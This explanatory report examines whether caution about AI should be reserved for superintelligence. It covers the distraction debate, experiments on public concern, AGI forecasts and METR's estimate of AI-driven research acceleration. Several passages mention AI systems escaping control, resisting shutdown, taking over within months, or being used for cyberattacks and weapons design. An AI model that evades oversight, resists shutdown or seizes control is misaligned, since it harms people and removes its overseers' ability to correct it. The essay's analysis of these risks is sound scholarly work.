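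Loss of control to a superintelligence is the only case at the long-term end on every question. Biased lending is at the near-term end on three of them, but its effects can last. If a bank wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, the parents may have no house to leave to their children. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present systems could irreversibly worsen inequality. Researchers may miss this question if they assume that only advanced AI has long-term effects.

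The division between near-term concerns and superintelligence risk works worst for AI that helps people make biological weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes by which AI might lead to human extinction. One is misuse or accident, particularly with biological and chemical weapons, and the other is AI that pursues goals of its own. Only the second usually assumes AGI or superintelligence. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The experiment shows that a narrow system can contribute to a very severe danger, but it is weak evidence about how likely an attack is, because somebody would still have had to make the chemicals.

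Cyberattacks are also put in the wrong category, though less consistently. AI systems can already break into companies, as they did in July 2026, so cyberattacks are a near-term concern when judged by capability. Their severity depends on the target. An attack on a shop's website is an ordinary crime, but one that shut down a region's hospitals and electricity in winter could kill thousands.

Mass job loss is hard to classify as either a near-term concern or a superintelligence risk. It may require systems better than today's but well short of AGI, and its effects would last longer than a recession without being permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that dividing concerns into two groups can lead researchers to neglect problems that fall between them. They suggest studying what particular industries might look like in five to ten years, which is roughly what a government would need to know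 to plan retraining.

The claim that extraordinary caution should be reserved for superintelligence makes caution depend on capability alone. It would therefore call for only ordinary caution about a model well below superintelligence, even if that model could help start a pandemic. Most defenders of the claim would probably not accept that. They could instead base extraordinary caution on the potential for extraordinary harm, but the claim would then apply to some systems that exist now or may exist soon.

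### How present systems could raise existential risk indirectly

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse or decline from which humanity could never recover. People usually associate existential risk from AI with superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that less capable systems can also increase existential risk by making other dangers worse.

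They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A war between great powers might not itself wipe out humanity, but it would make nuclear or biological attacks more likely and leave governments less able to respond to other threats. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI can have the same kind of effect in several ways:

| What AI does now or may soon do | The danger it could worsen | How |
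|---|---|---|
| Intensifies rivalry between states | Nuclear war, biological weapons, unsafe AGI | States fear falling behind, cut corners on safety and come closer to war |
| Spreads false or divisive material online | Pandemics, climate change | People distrust vaccines and politicians cannot agree on a response |
| Makes mass surveillance cheap | A lasting dictatorship | Opponents can no longer organize |
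| Helps design biological molecules | Engineered pandemics | More people can make a dangerous virus |

Most writers, including Ord, picture an existential catastrophe as one decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken markets, elections and public trust. A modest shock could then set off failures that spread from one to another until civilization collapses for good. For example, voters in a country might stop believing election results while criminals use AI to attack its banks every week. A failed harvest that the country would once have survived might then bring down its government, and the disorder might spread abroad.

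Nobody knows how much risk these routes add. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and they describe conclusions drawn from their causal diagram as speculative. They also deliberately omit most of AI's benefits, such as faster detection of outbreaks, so their argument does not establish whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, which makes the accumulative hypothesis hard to test before a collapse.

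Other researchers doubt particular links. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found several ways AI might lead to war but concluded that it probably would not. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argued that AI could not easily cause human extinction. He considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible threats, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to worsen both.

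The definition of existential risk also affects the result. Ord's definition includes permanent dictatorship, so mass surveillance can count as a route to existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to limit the term to extinction because most of the public argument is about extinction. Their definition largely excludes the surveillance route, although a permanent dictatorship would be just as bad under either definition.

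The indirect argument weakens the split between near-term concerns and superintelligence risk, even if the added risk is small. It doesn't follow that AI poses no existential risk for the next century just because superintelligence is a century away. People who care only about extinction also have a reason to care about disinformation during a pandemic. Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's present problems could help prevent extinction.

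The argument that near-term harms are risk factors for catastrophe can be taken too far. Almost anything that makes a society poorer or angrier could count as a risk factor, even a bad government budget. Biased lending might reduce trust in banks and government, but many uncertain steps separate that from the end of civilization. The better reason to stop biased lending is that it wrongs the people who are refused loans.

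The indirect argument also supports half of Ng and LeCun's position. Surveillance and the recommendation of false material are uses of AI, so governments can address them with rules on applications. The argument is therefore a reason not to reserve special caution for superintelligence, but it gives fairly little reason to regulate research.

### The distraction argument

Many people accept this distinction and want society to concentrate on near-term concerns. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About a month later, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for powerful AI, which benefits technology companies,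 and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, had already made this complaint in the *New York Times* in 2016, calling such worries a distraction from AI's real problems. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues. A commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the focus on "long-term imagined risks" wrongs people whom AI already harms, and listed datacentres' water and energy use among the neglected problems. Some people on the other side were also dismissive. Kasirzadeh recalls a CNN interview in which Hinton said that the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the industry, were not "existentially serious" in the way his were.

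The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the second piece, he accused the editors of ignoring a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrated the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

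Price suggests commercial flying as a crude guide for AI. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks humanity should accept no greater risk from AI that could destroy it. Ng's estimate for the Senate, 1 in 10 million over a century, matches this limit, although risk per flight and risk per century are hardly comparable. Price would also ask how sure Ng is of his method. If there is a 1% chance that the method is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the limit.

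One objection is that this rule could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Price replies that experts should decide which disasters are worth considering, and that the probabilities they give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, though he does not claim the experts are right. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not a neutral observer.

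Price's reply works well against the editorial's charge of "fearmongering", because *Nature* had no comparable body of expertise to justify dismissing Russell and others. It is weaker against the charge of distraction, because a danger can deserve attention and still take too much of it from other problems. Price answers that regulators should deal with both kinds of risk together, because specialists who ignore each other waste effort and because today's decisions limit later choices. This is advice about how people should divide time and money, and it doesn't address how they have actually divided them.

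### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the distraction argument as a set of premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

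Another premise is that these effects, if they occur, draw attention away from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument succeeds only if each effect exists, talk of existential risk caused it, and people working on present harms lose something as a result.

Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made people worry. They add that the new money could also pay for work on present harms. The argument that concern about superintelligence diverts money from these harms needs evidence that grants for studying bias, or the budgets of agencies that police it, shrank because funders turned to superintelligence. Figures for investment in AI companies don't provide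 that evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside AI executives. The executives were already powerful before anyone asked them about extinction, and tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. That comparison does not fully answer the critics, who are suspicious because AI companies emphasize the dangers of theirs.

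The evidence on how companies talk about present harms is better. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which would be odd if the company wanted to publicize future dangers. This evidence is now rather old, and by late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were openly asking for limits on advanced AI, which makes it easier to argue that companies direct attention to the future. But Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was asking for audits and for a government power to block models, which is hard to describe as self-regulation.

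In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians had not abandoned present problems.

They also deny that attention to one cause always takes attention away from another. Google searches for AI ethics had stayed steady or grown, and groups working on it still had funding. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias may spend its safety budget on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

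The paper finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. That is a fair judgment of the evidence the argument's supporters have offered, but it does not prove the argument false. Most of the paper's counterexamples are single cases from 2023 and 2024. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

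### Experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for sex and political outlook, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

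Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

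If the distraction argument is right about the public, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about bias, false information or job loss. The table shows by how many points the existential headlines changed the average rating. The researchers tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, so the last column gives a P value adjusted for that. Results with an adjusted value below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

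| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
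| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Only one of the seven results on immediate harm moved in the direction the distraction argument predicts. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. It deserves some weight because it was the largest change in the table. But it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category.

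Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, because the end of humanity would be far worse than widespread bias. Perhaps many of them were rating how seriously they took the subject.

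Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

### What the experiments cannot show about budgets and laws

The distraction argument is mainly about people who have to choose between dangers, such as a minister with one bill to introduce this year, a foundation with a fixed amount to give away, or an editor with one front page. Participants rating dangers don't have to choose, because they can give every one ten out of ten. Public ratings are also weak evidence about what decision-makers do, since officials may respond more to lobbyists, donors or their own reading than to public opinion.

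Hoes and Gilardi also measured some outcomes closer to politics, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main text concentrates on the ratings. Even a signature would show only what one person does after reading five headlines, not the effect of AI companies, campaigners and newspapers repeating the same warnings for several years.

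To study budgets, researchers would have to follow grants and agency staffing over several years and estimate what funders would have done if nobody had talked about superintelligence. To study lawmaking, they could examine which bills lost committee time to bills on catastrophic risk. That would be difficult because the release of ChatGPT increased interest in both near-term concerns and superintelligence risk at almost the same time.

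The American legislative record up to December 2026 gives the argument some support. Three states imposed duties on frontier developers, mainly to address catastrophic risks, while Colorado weakened its law against discrimination by AI before it took effect. But the Colorado rewrite followed a lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department, not a campaign about superintelligence.

The draft Great American AI Act is better evidence that protecting against catastrophe can weaken protection against present harms. In exchange for federal duties on frontier developers, it would have suspended some California rules on present concerns, such as the disclosure of training data. This trade-off arose because industry and its allies in Congress wanted to block state laws and the catastrophic-risk provisions helped win a Democrat's support, not because of inattention to present harms. The narrower preemption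 in the FRONTIER Act suggests that the two goals did not have to conflict so much.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that AI risks differ and that people have different priorities. They ask researchers to state which differences between risks they mean. Some of those differences are good reasons to treat biased lending and loss of control separately.

Near-term concerns and superintelligence risk rest on different kinds of evidence. An auditor can examine 10,000 of a bank's past lending decisions and calculate how often it refused similar applicants from different neighbourhoods. No comparable record exists of superintelligences escaping control, so researchers have to rely on theoretical arguments, experiments with weaker models and incidents such as the July attack, all of which require a large step from the evidence to the conclusion. A regulator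 that demanded such statistics before acting on loss of control would never act. Accepting thought experiments as proof of discrimination, however, would be unfair to banks.

The two jobs are also likely to suit different institutions. A lending regulator knows discrimination law and can order a bank to open its files, but it has no staff who can test whether a model would resist being shut down. Preventing loss of control may also require agreement between countries, whereas each country can regulate its own banks. Swoboda and colleagues use this need for agreement to defend the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasized existential risk. Climate summits likewise focus on global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

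The strongest reason is that a bank can correct its wrongful refusals, whereas humanity may have only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. They are responding to the claim that ordinary measures against carelessness and misuse would also prevent existential disasters, so studying superintelligence doesn't need much spending. Such measures would certainly help, but a society that learns mainly from its mistakes is badly prepared to prevent one that it could not survive.

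The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the remedy. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors treat many people for heart attacks they are not having because missing a real one could be fatal, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so serious. A regulator might sensibly accept more false alarms about loss of control than about a bank's loan system, provided each false alarm does not do too much harm.

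These reasons support distinguishing between AI risks, but not drawing the line at superintelligence. A released virus is as hard to call back as a rogue AI, so governments would have to stop either beforehand. If irreversible harm justifies special caution, then the worst cyberattacks and AI help with biological weapons belong in the same category as loss of control. Biased lending remains in the other category, because auditors, courts and compensation can mostly remedy it. Mass job loss still fits neither category well. Governments could not undo it by ordering companies to correct their software, but they would have years to respond with taxes, benefits and training.

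## The evidence on how far off superintelligence is

The claim that extraordinary caution can wait for superintelligence depends on a forecast that there will be time to adopt that caution later. In late 2026, published dates for very advanced AI ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different things.

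### What the forecasts measure

Three groups produce most of the figures people quote. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could take over the work inside AI companies, most recently in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI it uses. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" in surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences.

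| Milestone | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| AGI, on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition | A commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost |
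| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines without human help do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field |

These milestones need not arrive in this order. High-level machine intelligence requires robots that can do physical work, such as laying bricks and mending pipes. An AI system could become superintelligent before any robot can do that, so a late date for high-level machine intelligence is compatible with an early one for superintelligence. But an automated coder might write excellent software for years and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

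Some forecasts do not define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report* of 8 October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to judge the prediction right or wrong, because Benaich did not say what would count as AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he rated two of his previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

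### How the dates have moved

In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. They were right about the first ten years, which ended in 2026. Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni still holds, because he asked only about timing. The most common answer was also broad, since "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or 2300.

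Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys in 2016 and 2022 gave, on average, an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, 2,778 researchers brought that date forward to 2047 and gave a 10% chance by 2027. *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), sponsored content from MIT Technology Review Insights, repeats these figures and describes a steeper drop in other estimates of the time remaining, from 50 years when OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 to five years by the end of 2024.

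Some revisions have moved forecasts later. *AI 2027* described AI overtaking human thinking in many areas by 2027. In February 2026 its team estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November he and his colleagues moved that milestone to 2027. The dates are not strictly comparable because the milestones differ, but forecasts that change by years within nine months depend heavily on the latest data.

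### LeCun's and Ng's case for distance

LeCun has the most developed technical argument that human-level AI needs a new approach. He thinks text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, so a language model can write fluently about a glass falling off a table without a working model of how the glass would behave.

Alliancy describes LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, as a system that turns what it observes into a simplified internal description and learns to predict the next description. If someone pushes a glass, the system should predict that it will fall and probably break, without working out where each splinter will land. A robot could use such predictions to compare several actions before choosing one. LeCun also thinks the large AI companies are badly placed to develop this approach, because none of them dares to abandon language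 models and risk falling behind.

His argument rests on the premises that intelligence like ours requires a model of the physical world and that language models cannot acquire one. Researchers dispute the second premise. Developers now train models on images and video as well as text, and let them learn from the results of their own attempts at a task. The first premise may be true of a household robot, but it is less obviously true of a system that does mathematics or writes software.

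In Seoul in October, 박 reported, LeCun himself said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics, software and experiments on computers. If language models can do much of that work, they could help people invent the world models that LeCun considers necessary. He could reply that programming was never the difficult part, and that a new approach to AI requires a kind of insight that language models lack.

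Ng's view is harder to use as a forecast. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His estimate for the Senate gave the odds of extinction over a century, not a date for superintelligence. Constantin noted that Ng's wording had barely changed between 2023 and September 2026. He may have recognized early that the excitement was exaggerated, but models improved greatly during those three years, and he has not said what evidence would change his mind.

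### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that these horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, they double about every three and a half months.

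LeCun expects progress to be gradual, but gradual progress can still be fast. A horizon that grows tenfold a year gets only about 21% longer each month, but after three years it is a thousand times longer. His argument that an all-powerful system won't appear overnight therefore does little to show when one could appear. In September 2026 he said superintelligence would not arrive within three years, which allows for it in 2030.

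The trend may not continue. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. It still gives a median of three years to AGI. The evidence is also limited because most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the answers. A model that finishes a day's programming might still fail at a day's work for a hospital manager, who deals with vague goals and uncooperative colleagues.

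### AI's share of AI research

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected the laboratories' own figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 people who wrote the paper include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

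Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. If a programmer decides exactly what a piece of code should do and has a model type it out, the model has written all the code but saved her only part of the work. The 26% figure is more informative, but Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to classify the work.

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation did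 not explain it.

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

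Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tailor their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR treated the employees' figure as very weak evidence, since it came from informal polls on the company's messaging system. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. A twelvefold gain for individuals would also not make a company twelve times faster, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for her experiment to run.

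The estimate of a doubling also has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. They can't easily check it against public models, because the recent progress comes largely from models Anthropic has not released, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

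Nevertheless, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In May 2026, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found it too early to tell. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

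People still direct this research. METR found that it advances mainly through researchers who use AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a post summarizing the findings, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. This is the best current evidence that AI's improvement is not yet self-sustaining. It also gives LeCun some support, since he would expect language models to fall short on those contributions.

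The margin of safety may be small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether faster research would sustain itself

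Recursive self-improvement could happen through better software alone. AI systems would find ways to make AI more capable or more efficient, so the same chips could run more and better AI systems, which would find further improvements. But as the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists express the balance as r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The workforce then more than doubles, and the next round goes faster. If r is 0.7, the same doubling makes the software only about 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

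Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if those values held after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on limited data from a period when people did the research.

The need for computation might well get in the way too, because new ideas have to be tested. The limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Some results from very small experiments already predict what happens at larger scales, but other methods may fail when developers scale them up.

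Training time is another limit, since a large run can take three months or more. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken by each round of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new generation of models needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the AI researchers became. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could still be far too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

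Estimates of how fast AI will advance vary widely with their assumptions. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and found that growth became explosive within six years. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. They mention "tentative" extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

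### New forecasts in November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

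| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters on the team now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

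The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they depend heavily on about a year of data from one company. If the true speed-up is 1.3, most of these dates are too early. Choosing the model runs that fit METR's figure also does not correct whatever made the model wrong in August, and Lifland and colleagues say they reached no firm conclusion about the cause. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors.

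Others made similar forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. The news site Defense One reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Clark (2026) had reached his view before METR's report, writing in *Import AI 455* in May that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI would automate AI research from end to end. The Decoder reported that he gave roughly a 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

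### How far to trust expert surveys

The best recent evidence for a longer wait comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR's report. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the year in which experts expect AGI, but that figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The institute also published the experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, so one can estimate the overall chances by multiplying each by 0.8:

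- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the panel's median answers to separate questions may come from different people. Even on these figures, the experts saw a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years.

Small changes in a question's wording can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

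The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists, so even a sceptic should give a high number if he expects his colleagues to be easily impressed. The institute had to revise its first report on this panel after critics found an error involving a question of this type.

Forecasters' records are another reason for doubt. The panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. If task length tripled each year from the Mythos result, as it did before 2024, it would reach eight hours in under 11 months.

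Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress.

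These misses are a good reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but we can't work out from them how much earlier. AI can improve quickly on tests and slowly in ordinary work. Observer notes that AI agents have made large advances in coding and research, while their commercial launches have disappointed. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many for which nobody has a good test.

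### Who gains from which forecast

Forecasters on both sides have commercial interests at stake. Among those who expect a long wait, LeCun has a stake in AMI Labs, and Ng runs a fund that builds companies on existing AI. On the other side, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Rapid progress is good news for investors, although Amodei's warnings about catastrophe are not. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Benaich, who predicted AGI in 2027, invests in AI companies.

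In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which stated that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but most of them gain if their employers look successful. They were asking for tools to slow AI development down, which suggests they weren't trying to promote their employers' products, though critics who suspect regulatory capture would disagree.

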